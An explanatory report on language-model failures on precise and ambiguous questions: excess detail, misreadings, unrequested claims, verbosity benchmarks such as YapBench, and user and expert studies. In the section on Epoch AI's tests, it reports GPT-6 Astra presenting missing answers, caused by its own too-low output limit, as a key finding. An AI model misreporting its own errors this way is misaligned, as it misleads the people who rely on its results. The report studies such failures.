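# How language models go wrong on precise and ambiguous questions: excess detail, misreading and unrequested information

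## What does a good answer to a precise or an ambiguous question look like?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word. At this stage, it may well continue a question with more questions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers typically show it sample replies, ask people which of two replies they prefer, and use those preferences to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. Many assistants also use retrieved context, which is passages that software fetches from documents or the web and supplies with the question.

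The best-known fault of language models is hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. But a reply can also fail the person who asked without containing anything false. It may put the answer after four paragraphs of detail, answer a related question instead of the one asked, or add claims that nobody asked for. To call any of these a failure, we need a standard for what the reply should have been, which depends on the kind of question.

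### Kinds of question

A precise question, like "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", has one short correct answer, such as a date, a name or a figure. The wording of an ambiguous question allows two or more readings with different answers. An underspecified question leaves out information needed to answer it, such as the year or the country.

Linguists make a similar distinction between single words. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, contrast ambiguous words such as "bank", which has unrelated meanings, with underspecified ones such as "animal", which covers dogs and much else. They trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which invented words replaced pairs of real ones, so that "structalade" stood for both structure and marmalade, and "papango" for both mango and papaya. Internally, the models separated the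 two meanings of words like "structalade" according to context but kept words like "papango" general. The experiment used tiny models and single words, so it settles little about how an assistant treats a whole question, though it suggests that the distinction is more than a matter of labels.

Whole questions are messier. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use "underspecified" for any question that has no single interpretation without further context, and they sort such questions into four types:

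- A necessary component is missing: "what's the capital?", with no country.
- A word or name has an open reference: "the Giants" are a football team and also a baseball team.
- The perspective or granularity is open: someone who asks when the First World War broke out may mean the political or the military event.
- The standard is open: a request for the best smartwatches of 2023 depends on what "best" means.

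On the narrower definitions, the Giants question is ambiguous and the capital question is underspecified. An assistant can give the answer for both teams in two lines, but it can't sensibly list every capital in the world, so it has to assume a country or ask for one. Many questions are both ambiguous and underspecified. For example, the question in the paper's title doesn't specify which championship is meant, what "richest" measures, or what date it applies to.

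### Grice's maxims

The usual standard for a good reply comes from the philosopher of language Paul Grice. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats conversation as a cooperative effort in which each party expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Grice sets out maxims for this under four headings. Quality covers truth and adequate evidence, and manner covers clear, brief and orderly expression. Quantity has two maxims: "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Relation has one: "Be relevant."

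Grice explained the headings with examples from everyday work. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth might be useful later.

Grice was less sure of the second maxim of quantity, which warns against saying too much, than of the first. He allowed that saying too much might only waste time and not breach cooperation at all. But he answered that surplus information can raise side issues, and that hearers may assume it has a point and look for one. In a related example, someone asks whether a thing is so, and the speaker volunteers that it is certainly so and lists the evidence. The hearer may end up less convinced than if the speaker had just said yes. Grice also suspected that the maxim of relevance already rules out surplus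 information, which would make the second maxim of quantity redundant. He thought a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says what they believe to be false.

The maxims can also conflict. In one of Grice's examples, a traveller asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The traveller needs more detail, but a speaker who doesn't know the town could only add it by guessing. Similarly, when an assistant doesn't know an exact figure, its best reply may be a partial answer or an abstention (declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known).

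Grice devised his four headings for conversation between people. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) argues that they remain necessary for conversation with machines, but that they need some rewording and two additions, benevolence and transparency. For short factual questions, the original four cover most of what a good answer needs.

### Four tests of an answer

Grice's scheme yields four tests for any reply:

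1. Is it true?
2. Does it address the question?
3. Is it complete, in the sense of giving the person enough?
4. Does it leave out what the person does not need?

A good answer is the minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is correct, clear and enough for the person asking. Any text beyond that is excess detail.

Researchers do not always keep the four apart. In *Not What, But How* (2026), an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades other models' replies, gives each reply an independent yes-or-no label for each of Grice's headings. A single label for quantity covers both unnecessary details and omissions, so it is unclear from a "no" which of the two went wrong. The label for quality covers whether a reply seems genuine and reliable, not whether it is factually correct, so a fluent wrong answer could pass. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) does separate the two failures of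 quantity, calling them padding and omission. A reply pads if it conveys anything beyond the content the listener needs, and omits if it leaves out any of that content. The paper proves that either fault prevents the listener from fully recovering the needed content. For padding, however, the proof depends on how the paper measures recovery, and whether padding hinders real readers has to be tested empirically.

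A reply to the question "What was Apple's revenue in 2023?" can pass some of the four tests and fail others. Apple's *FY23 Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* report total net sales of $383,285 million for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2023. The table shows how six possible replies do on each test. Completeness and economy are scored against the question as the reply interprets it, so that one misreading does not count as three failures.

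| Reply | True? | Addresses the question? | Complete? | Free of excess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$383.3 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended on 30 September 2023." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "$338.3 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended on 30 September 2023." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Apple had revenue of $89.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2023." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "More than $300 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended on 30 September 2023." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
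| "$383.3 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended on 30 September 2023. The iPhone brought in $200.6 billion, services $85.2 billion, wearables, home products and accessories $39.8 billion, the Mac $29.4 billion and the iPad $28.3 billion. Net income was $97.0 billion." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "$383.3 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended on 30 September 2023, a record for the company." | No | Yes | Yes | No |

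The first reply is the good one. Each of the next four fails exactly one of the four tests, so no test can replace another.

The reply about the quarter is a misreading, which means that it answers a different question from the one asked by dropping, changing or inventing part of it. It helps to split a question into its intent constraints, the separate requirements it contains. This question has three: the company, the measure and the period. The reply changes the period. A reply of $97.0 billion in net income would change the measure, and one of $200.6 billion would cover only one of the company's products. All three figures are real and come from the same accounts. The quarterly figure is easy to pick up because it is the revenue figure at the top of the press release in which Apple (2023) announced its results on 2 November. If the reply had given $89.5 billion as Apple's revenue "in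 2023", without mentioning a quarter, it would also have been false.

The last reply contains an added claim, a factual statement that the question did not call for, and this one is false. Apple's net sales fell 2.8 percent in fiscal 2023, from $394,328 million the year before. The November announcement did include records, but they were for iPhone revenue in a September quarter and for services revenue. A grader who checks only for the right figure would mark the reply correct, even though it would leave the person who asked with a false belief about the company.

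Excess detail and added claims overlap, but they are different. The product figures in the fifth reply are both. A sentence that restates the question is excess detail but adds no claim. An added claim can be what the person needed, even if they didn't ask for it. For example, someone who plans to compare fiscal 2023 with fiscal 2022 benefits from knowing that fiscal 2023 had an extra week. Grice noted that speakers often cannot know how a hearer will use the information they give, which makes the fourth test the hardest for an outsider to apply. Two sensible graders can agree on every fact in a reply but disagree on whether the asker needed the last sentence. A grader may also have a length bias, a tendency to score longer replies higher at equal quality.

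### A precise question with two answers

The good reply needs to include the date when the fiscal year ended because "2023" has two readings. Most people who say "2023" mean January to December, but in Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), the company's annual report to the US securities regulator, a year means a fiscal year unless Apple specifies otherwise, and the fiscal year ends on the last Saturday of September.

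Readers can also calculate a calendar-year figure from Apple's quarterly accounts. The *FY24 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements* give two October-to-December quarters. The *FY23 Q3 Consolidated Financial Statements* give the June quarter and a nine-month total, so readers can find the March quarter by subtraction.

| Quarter ended | Net sales ($ million) | In fiscal 2023? | In calendar 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
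| 31 December 2022 | 117,154 | Yes | No |
| 1 April 2023 | 94,836 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 July 2023 | 81,797 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 September 2023 | 89,498 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 December 2023 | 119,575 | No | Yes |
| Total for fiscal 2023 | 383,285 | | |
| Total for calendar 2023 | 385,706 | | |

So a quarter that falls entirely in 2022 counts towards fiscal 2023, and Apple (2024) announced October to December 2023 as the first quarter of fiscal 2024. The calendar total is a sum of Apple's figures and does not appear in these statements. It is $2.4 billion higher than the fiscal total, although it covers 52 weeks rather than 53.

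In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) offer a usable rule for judging whether a gap of 0.6 percent matters, drawn from their work on Indian mutual funds. An open point in a question is material if settling it differently would change the answer by more than the reporting tolerance. The choice of year is immaterial to someone who wants to know whether Apple is a company of tens or hundreds of billions, but it may well be material to someone comparing Apple with a firm whose financial year ends in December. The spread is wider in the fund case. An assistant asked for one fund's returns could defend at least five figures between 13.66 and 15.67 percent a year, depending on the version of the fund, the period and whether the investor paid in monthly or all at once.

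Yadav and colleagues also rank the responses in order of preference. If the assistant knows the relevant facts about the person, it should answer on that basis. If it doesn't, it should state the basis it has used and name any alternatives that matter. It should ask which reading the person has in mind only when it has no basis to go on, and it should decline when the data cannot supply an answer. Others might put the clarifying question earlier, particularly where a wrong guess would have serious consequences. For Apple the order seems right. The company reports by fiscal year, which is a reasonable default, so the assistant can give the fiscal figure, say that it is fiscal, and add "about $385.7 billion for the calendar year" if the difference could matter. Asking "Which year do you mean?" would make the person send another message just to spare them half a sentence of reading.

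If someone asks for Apple's 2023 revenue, a bare "$383.3 billion" is a good answer if they meant the fiscal year. If they meant the calendar year, it is the wrong figure, and nothing in the answer tells them so. Yadav and colleagues use the term frame collapse for cases where the model settles on one interpretation without establishing it or stating it. Checking the number against Apple's accounts would not expose the problem, because the number appears there.

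Even here, it is sometimes right to decline to give the exact figure requested. Someone who needs revenue for exactly 1 January to 31 December cannot get it from these quarterly totals, because Apple closed the quarter on 30 December. The best available reply gives $385.7 billion for the 52 weeks to that date and notes that the last day of the year is missing.

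## Which of these failures do users and experts report?

People often rate an assistant highly even when it fails to help them. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States to use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and submit the conversations they thought worth reflecting on. The students rated their satisfaction with these conversations at 4.19 out of 5 on average, but they did not get what they wanted in 45 of the 194 conversations that the researchers could analyse (23 percent).

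### Failures that depend on the user's goal

Each submission included the transcript, the student's purpose, a note on how the conversation had gone, and a rating. Two researchers coded every conversation separately, reading the purpose and note before the transcript, and then settled their disagreements. They recorded a failure only if the note or rating indicated one, and they assigned each failed conversation one main failure type.

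| Main failure | Conversations | Mean satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answered a different question or framed the task unhelpfully | 15 | 2.80 |
| The student was dissatisfied, but the cause was unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts did not produce a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
| ChatGPT made a factual error or hallucinated | 7 | 3.57 |
| ChatGPT refused or lacked a capability | 1 | 4.00 |
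| ChatGPT did not supply adequate sources | 1 | 4.00 |

The largest group consists mostly of misreadings, which some researchers call intent hallucinations. One student pasted in a quoted passage for grammatical analysis, and ChatGPT didn't recognise that it was a quotation. The table has no row for excess detail. The researchers counted a long-winded reply as a success if it eventually gave the student what they needed, so the table doesn't show how often ChatGPT said too much.

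Most of the failures were hard to see from the transcript alone. In one conversation, a student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave a rating of 4 out of 5, and wrote that the replies were "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time." The exchange looked productive, and only the student's comment showed that it contained wrong facts and citations.

Students reported failure in 30 percent of conversations with at least one follow-up message, compared with 12 percent of those with a single exchange. Ojewale and colleagues take this as a sign that students often continue a conversation because of difficulty rather than interest. Some students did describe working around a model that had misunderstood them, but hard tasks probably also take more messages and fail more often regardless of what the model does.

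The 23 percent covers only conversations that students chose to submit. They could submit both good and bad experiences, so the rate across everything they asked could be higher or lower. The study also doesn't identify which of ChatGPT's underlying models produced the replies.

### True answers to a different question

Specialists can catch misreadings that a student might accept. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge answers about their own papers. Two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions and commented on the replies, and the team sorted the comments into types of error. Ten other scientists and engineers then wrote 12 questions each, criticised the replies freely, and finally went through a checklist based on the error types. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model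 from 2023, which used context retrieved from the papers.

The resulting schema has 20 error patterns in seven categories. One category covers how the model interprets the question, and it contains two patterns:

- **Misinterpretation:** the model misunderstands the question, and this leads to an incorrect answer. One expert asked how the researchers had reconciled differences between real-world and simulated data. The reply discussed how to make simulations more faithful, whereas the paper had described how to convert the two sets of data so that they could be compared.
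- **Redirection:** the model answers a related question instead. Another expert asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, which are components that bend light by diffraction, and received an account of their properties and uses. The expert's verdict was "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked."

Both are misreadings, and the difference between them is small, since the reply about simulations also answers a different question. The distinction still helps in checking answers, because a reader who looks up each statement in a redirected answer may find them all true and never notice that the question was not answered.

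Some misreadings came from a lack of background knowledge. One expert asked about the benefits of a safety system in "nominal operation", although the system engages only in a crash, and the model did not recognise that a crash cannot count as nominal operation. The team did not treat every unexpected reading as an error. When a question asked how qualitative findings had complemented or contradicted quantitative ones, they accepted a reply about how interviews added nuance to survey trends, even though the reply did not go through the findings one by one.

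The next table shows how many of the ten experts raised selected problems, first unprompted and then with the checklist.

| Problem | Experts, unprompted | Experts, with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the question | 8 | 1 |
| Redirected the question | 1 | 2 |
| Included irrelevant or unnecessary information | 8 | 1 |
| Was wordy or repetitive | 8 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
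| Lacked details | 8 | 1 |
| Fabricated all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

These are counts of people, so they don't measure how often answers fail. An expert who found one of twelve replies wordy counts the same as one who found all twelve wordy. The two phases also included few precise questions. Of the 188 questions, only 9 asked the model to confirm or deny a discrete fact, and another 24 asked for technical details such as experimental parameters. Most of the rest asked for explanation, comparison or criticism.

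### Too much detail and too little

Martin-Boyle and colleagues distinguish incorrect answers from incomplete ones, because an answer can be either, both or neither. When asked how a team had tested its microphones before using them, the model correctly listed four kinds of measurement but left out the settings and equipment. The experts considered the answer misleading because the performance figures depend on those details. Checking each statement against the paper would not have revealed the omission. Fixing an incomplete answer means finding what is missing, while an incorrect one has to be verified and corrected.

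The same model also gave too much information. One expert asked for the main technical proposition of a paper and received justifications and a discussion of its impact. "I didn't ask for that," the expert said. But some experts wanted comprehensive technical detail, while others called the same level of detail verbose. Since even experienced scientists and engineers disagreed when judging answers about their own work, there may be no single length that would satisfy a broader public.

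Ordinary users complain about length too. For *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited crowd workers in the United States between December 2024 and January 2025. Each worker chatted on any topic with one of six models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Llama 3 model, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1. An automated interviewer running on GPT-4o then asked about the experience. The researchers kept 1,206 sessions after removing incomplete and low-quality ones. Verbosity was a recurring complaint ("the bot talks too much"), and users strongly preferred concise replies. Some asked for more detailed and personal answers, and one suggested that the model ask follow-up questions to learn what the user needed.

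A language model converted the interview answers into scores from 1 (bad) to 3 (good). Across the six models, understanding the request scored 2.60 and meeting the user's needs scored 2.29. This fits the experts' experience of replies that are on topic but don't deliver the answer, but it is weaker evidence than the experts' comments because a model inferred the scores from what users said. On a sample that people also scored, their scores for these dimensions correlated with the model's at about 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The same users gave an average rating of 4.58 out of 5 when the interviewer asked for one directly, although their general impressions in conversation scored only 1.97 out of 3.

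The right amount of detail may depend on what the person already knows. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) studied 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. They used GPT-4 Turbo to estimate each user's expertise from the user's messages and, from Copilot's replies alone, the level of expertise those replies assumed. By these estimates, the replies assumed more expertise than the user had in 57 percent of conversations and less in 4 percent.

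Replies that aimed below the user's expertise went with lower satisfaction, but the link was weak and explained about 3 percent of the variation. The correlation was small and negative (−0.15) for complex tasks, such as analysing or creating something, and practically zero for simple tasks of remembering or understanding. Precise questions are mostly simple tasks, so the study gives little reason to think that a reply to "When did the war end?" must match the asker's expertise. GPT-4 estimated the satisfaction scores from the conversations, and Palta and colleagues note that all their results are correlational. They also did not measure excess detail directly, and a reply that aims too low may either explain things the user already knows or leave out technical material an expert wants.

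### Errors that people do not notice

The last row of the experts' table shows how easily even specialists miss citation errors. The ten experts were reading about their own papers, yet only one set out to check the citations without being prompted. Others noticed errors in them only by chance, as when one expert saw mistakes in their own name. With the checklist, eight experts found such errors according to the paper's table, although its text names only five.

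Students in the ChatGPT study had even less information to help them spot errors. Conversations with factual errors received a mean rating of 3.57, well above those with misreadings. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that some students detected only part of what was wrong, and treat their seven cases as a minimum. A misreading is easier to notice because the user knows what they asked, but someone who asks for a date they don't know may have no reason to doubt a wrong one. So although misreadings outnumber factual errors in that study, ChatGPT did not necessarily make more of them.

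Asking people how satisfied they are does not solve this. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with hallucinations and least with refusals. A developer who relied on such ratings would have reason to prefer a fluent guess to a refusal. Most of the ten experts preferred a refusal to a guess, and praised responses stating that the model could not read a figure.

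Researchers can also look for dissatisfaction that users never express. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) has GPT-5.1 judge from a single message whether a user is dissatisfied, even if the message contains no complaint. This may pick up irritation, but it can't reveal errors that didn't bother the user. Users can also be wrong when they complain. In one message classed as frustration in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a student told ChatGPT it was wrong on the grounds that a friend had scored 84 out of 100.

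### Why the counts cannot be combined

These studies sort complaints differently, which makes them hard to pool into one ranking of failures. The scientists could give one answer several error labels, while each failed student conversation received only one. *WildFeedback* (2024), which draws on users' reactions in conversation, has a separate label for insufficient detail but puts disagreements about length under style, together with tone and the choice between bullet points and paragraphs. It therefore counts a reply that is too short as lacking substance, but one that is too long as a mismatch of style. Any comparison between the two labels would reflect this classification as well as the replies themselves.

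The way researchers ask also affects which failures people report. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a user survey, found that hallucination and censorship were the most prominent themes in 170 written answers about frustrations. Among the students' failed conversations, factual errors ranked fourth and there was one refusal. People asked about their general frustrations may recall the episodes that annoyed them most, while a report on one conversation can include a less memorable failure. The survey also covered several assistants and a different group of people, and its counts only roughly indicate what was on respondents' minds.

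An older study by Kim and colleagues collected ChatGPT replies that users had found dissatisfying. Users complained of misunderstood intent, vague content and factual errors, among other problems, so the main complaints are not new. Because the study included only dissatisfying replies, it cannot show how common they are.

### What current models get wrong at work

The expert, interview and Copilot studies all tested models that have since been replaced. More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they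 would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

Two of the failures involved judging what matters. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test, although its own set-up had caused them. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, crammed so much information into the chart that it communicated poorly. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

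The next month's results covered newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities.

Epoch's tasks are long assignments judged by one organisation's standards, so the scores do not measure how often a current model pads or misreads a short question. In the October test, models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Precise questions are among the most clearly defined tasks, so current models may well handle them better than these averages suggest.

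## How much do models say beyond what was asked?

Some users complain that assistants are too wordy. To measure the excess, researchers have to decide how long each reply should have been. They have used handwritten minimal answers, the reference answers in existing question sets, and a fixed limit of three tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes).

### YapBench

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts for which a short reply is best. The prompts fall into three categories:

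- **Nearly empty prompts (60):** these include "...", "help" and "42". The best reply is a brief acknowledgement or a short clarifying question.
- **Short factual questions (126):** these are precise questions about capitals, authors, chemical symbols, simple sums and the like.
- **One-line coding tasks (118):** each asks for a single command or line of code.

For every prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer as a baseline. They shortened it until removing anything more would have made it wrong or unclear, and they rewrote or dropped prompts on which they kept disagreeing. A reply's YapScore is the number of characters by which it exceeds the baseline:

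YapScore = max(0, reply length − baseline length)

For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. Five possible replies would score as follows.

| Reply | Characters | YapScore |
|---|---|---|
| "George Orwell" | 13 | 0 |
| "George Orwell wrote 1984." | 25 | 12 |
| "George Orwell wrote 1984, a novel published in 1949." | 52 | 39 |
| "Orwell" | 6 | 0 |
| "Aldous Huxley" | 13 | 0 |

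The researchers then take each model's median score in each category, so that a few very long replies do not dominate, and average the three medians to get its YapIndex. The length excludes formatting marks and any reasoning before the answer that the provider reports separately.

Borisov and colleagues tested 62 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 76 entries. They used no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), so products such as the ChatGPT app may behave differently. The table shows selected results, measured in excess characters.

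| Model | Nearly empty prompts | Factual questions | Coding tasks | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
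| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, came first, and GLM-4.5 came last with an index 63 times as high. About nine-tenths of GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over GPT-5.2 comes from the nearly empty prompts. On factual questions, the two differ by only 13.5 characters, or two to three words, and GPT-5 was the tersest model. Across all 76 entries, the median score on factual questions was about 127 characters, or roughly twenty words, more than the question needed.

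Newer models were slightly wordier. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. With that few models, a correlation this weak could well be chance. Reasoning had no consistent effect. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, tripled the index of Qwen-Plus and halved that of DeepSeek V3.2. Developers have since replaced the newest models in this test, so the ranking describes the start of 2026.

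The nearly empty prompts produced some of the oddest replies. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash covered *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow, the baseball player Jackie Robinson, Lewis Carroll, Spider-Man and the computer code for an asterisk. Given the same prompt, GPT-5.2 mentioned the *Hitchhiker's Guide* and asked for context. Given "1", DeepSeek V3.2 described the message as ambiguous in its reasoning and listed a clarifying question as an option, but its reply opened with facts about the number one.

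### What a YapScore misses

Borisov and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines are judgement calls. They give the baseline for the freezing point of water in Celsius as "0°C" in one table and "0" in another. This two-character difference is trivial next to GLM-4.5's median of 985.5 on factual questions, but it is nearly a quarter of GPT-5's median of 8.5.

Some baselines may also be too short for the person asking. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by low precipitation rather than heat. Someone who expected the Sahara might think "Antarctica" alone was a mistake, so the explanation is arguably part of a sufficient answer. The list of the three largest deserts that followed is harder to justify. Similarly, a clarifying question that lists the likely meanings scores worse than "Please rephrase", even if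 it saves the user effort.

YapBench doesn't check whether replies are correct, so a short wrong answer like "Aldous Huxley" would get a perfect score of zero. Borisov and colleagues left out this check because they assumed almost any assistant can answer the factual and coding prompts correctly. That is a fair assumption about the answer itself, but not about the claims that follow it. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury but added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though the same reply gave Mercury's diameter as 4,879 km and Pluto's as 2,377 km. YapBench counts the characters in this false claim the same way it would if the claim were true.

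The score also doesn't depend on where the answer appears. Two equally long replies get the same score even if one answers the question in its first sentence, so the user can stop reading there, and the other makes the user search for the answer in its fourth paragraph.

The researchers also estimated the cost of the extra text. At prices from the end of 2025, it was highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $2.71 per thousand prompts. For someone asking a single question, the time spent reading the extra text probably matters more than the money.

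### What the extra text contains

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) compared the average length of replies from 12 models with that of reference answers, most of them written by people. They used 1,024 questions from each of five public question sets. The table gives the average lengths, in tokens, for four of the models.

| Question set | Reference answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 2 9B | Phi-3 mini |
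|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (varied instructions) | 68.3 | 78.2 | 123.3 | 152.3 | 1,445.1 |
| GooAQ (Google searches) | 27.4 | 63.1 | 142.3 | 162.4 | 1,333.9 |
| MS MARCO (Bing searches) | 22.8 | 40.3 | 127.8 | 138.8 | 1,620.0 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 7.1 | 23.4 | 44.7 | 25.1 | 1,215.6 |
| TweetQA (tweets) | 4.0 | 12.7 | 22.8 | 44.8 | 1,671.7 |

GPT-4o mini's replies exceeded the reference answers by 19 tokens on TweetQA, about a sentence, and by 115 on GooAQ, a full paragraph. The ratios were similar, with replies 5.7 times the reference length on TweetQA and 5.2 times on GooAQ, but the number of extra tokens probably matters more to a reader.

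The figures for Phi-3 mini likely reflect a failure to stop, which is a different fault from giving a thorough answer. Its replies averaged nearly 1,700 tokens when four would have been enough, close to the limit of about 2,000 at which the researchers cut replies off.

Two of the researchers marked up 500 replies from ten models to find out what the extra text was. They both marked the first 50 and agreed reasonably well (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Most of their disagreements were about what counted as redundant. The last row of the table below is the remainder after subtracting the figures that Poddar and colleagues give for the other categories.

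| Content | Share of all text | Share of the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer, right or wrong | 42% | – |
| Additional helpful information | 21% | 36% |
| Irrelevant text | 18% | 31% |
| Reasoning and explanations | 11.5% | 20% |
| Conversational phrases, such as "I hope that helps!" | 5.2% | 9% |
| Repetition of earlier content | about 2% | about 4% |

So well over half of the text was excess by the strictest standard. The largest part of the excess was additional information, which this report calls added claims, such as the remark that Paris is a centre of art and culture after naming it as the capital of France. Pleasantries made up less than a tenth of the excess.

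The large share of irrelevant text comes mainly from the Llama 3 and Phi-3 models. Replies from the GPT, Gemma 2 and Mistral models were mostly the minimal answer, with a moderate amount of additional information. The mix was similar within each model family, so Poddar and colleagues infer that training matters more than size. They also found that newer models added more information and explanation than older ones, which gave a larger share of minimal answers. This agrees with the weak trend in YapBench, although the two studies share some models.

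In about 19 percent of the replies, the minimal answer did not come first. Usually a conversational opening preceded it, so most of these replies delayed the answer by only a phrase or two.

When the researchers added the instruction "Only provide the minimal answer", much of the extra text disappeared and replies became about 60 percent shorter on average. Overlap with the reference answers generally improved, mainly because the replies contained less unmatched text, although they covered slightly less of the reference content.

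### Wordy answers from models told to be brief

Models are sometimes wordy even when told to be brief. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions whose reference answers had at most three words. Four of the five question sets came with a text to search, from research papers to whole books, and the fifth used reworked exam questions. They asked for a single phrase, specified three words and told the models not to explain. They counted any answer of more than three tokens as wordy and named this behaviour verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who talk more when they are unsure.

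All 14 models gave some wordy answers on every dataset. On average, Llama 3 70B was wordy in 13.6 percent of its answers and Mixtral 8x7B in 52.3 percent. The paper's abstract gives 50.4 percent for "GPT-4", but this is GPT-4o's rate on NarrativeQA, the dataset where it was wordy most often. GPT-4o's average was 29.4 percent.

Zhang and colleagues read the wordy answers that were not fully correct, for six combinations of model and question set, and found five types.

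| Type | Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Listing several answers | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player has run the fastest 40-yard dash? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
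| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur? | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore", in quotation marks |

None of these answers would seem long to a user, and the last has only two words. The rule finds small departures from a strict instruction, so its rates don't measure how often a model writes a paragraph when a name would be enough. A repeated question only takes time to read, but a list of several answers leaves the user to guess which one is right.

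The wordy answers also matched the reference answers less well. The researchers measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. Averaged over all models and question sets, recall was 12 points higher for concise answers than for wordy ones. The largest gap was 27.6 points, for Llama 3 70B on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, where its concise answers averaged 55.8 percent and its wordy ones 28.2. Recall favours longer answers, which contain more words that might match, so the scoring does not explain the gap. On a set of Wikipedia questions, however, Claude 3 Haiku's wordy answers scored 9 points higher than its concise ones.

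The size of the gap depends on the definition of wordiness. In the workshop version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) replaced the three-token rule with an LLM judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which compared each reply with the reference answer. Its verdicts matched a person's in 93 of 100 test cases. With this detector, the average gap on Qasper fell from 20.3 points to 13.5, and the gap for Llama 3 70B fell to 24.1. The 2025 paper's headline rates of wordiness are the same as in 2024, so they presumably still use the old rule.

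### How uncertainty can produce extra words

In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were. For three open models, they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigned low probabilities to the words it produced. For a closed model, they measured how much several answers to the same question differed. In all four models, uncertainty rose with the length of the answer, and it rose sharply at around three tokens.

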